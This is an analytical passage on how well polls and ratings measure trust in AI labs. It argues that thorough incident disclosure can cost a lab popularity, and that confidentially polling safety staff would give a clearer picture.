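The four polls don't form a trend because their questions differ. "Businesses" in the Gallup survey includes banks that use chatbots, while "tech leaders" in Pew's 2026 poll includes people who don't work on AI. Gallup repeated its question, and the share of people with at least some trust rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Stanford's researchers found that AI developers became less open between 2024 and 2025, so people may have grown more trusting while getting less information.

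A poll can't show much about one leader if people distrust all of them. In CNBC's poll, even the most trusted executive was trusted by only about a third of young Americans. An answer from someone who would distrust the head of any large AI company isn't evidence about Altman in particular, even if that general suspicion is justified.

Honest disclosure can make a lab less popular. Suppose two labs each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One monitors its models well, finds 19 and publishes them all, while the other monitors badly, finds three and publishes one. The first lab will get 19 bad headlines and the second only one, so a poll could easily favour the second lab, which deserves less trust. OpenAI took this risk when it published its incident reports.

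Ratings have the opposite weakness, since a lab can earn marks for publishing an impressive policy that it doesn't follow. If an outsider confidentially polled a lab's safety staff, the results would probably be more informative than either. Staff could say whether managers had delayed bad news or pressed them to soften a test result, which most of the public can't find out.
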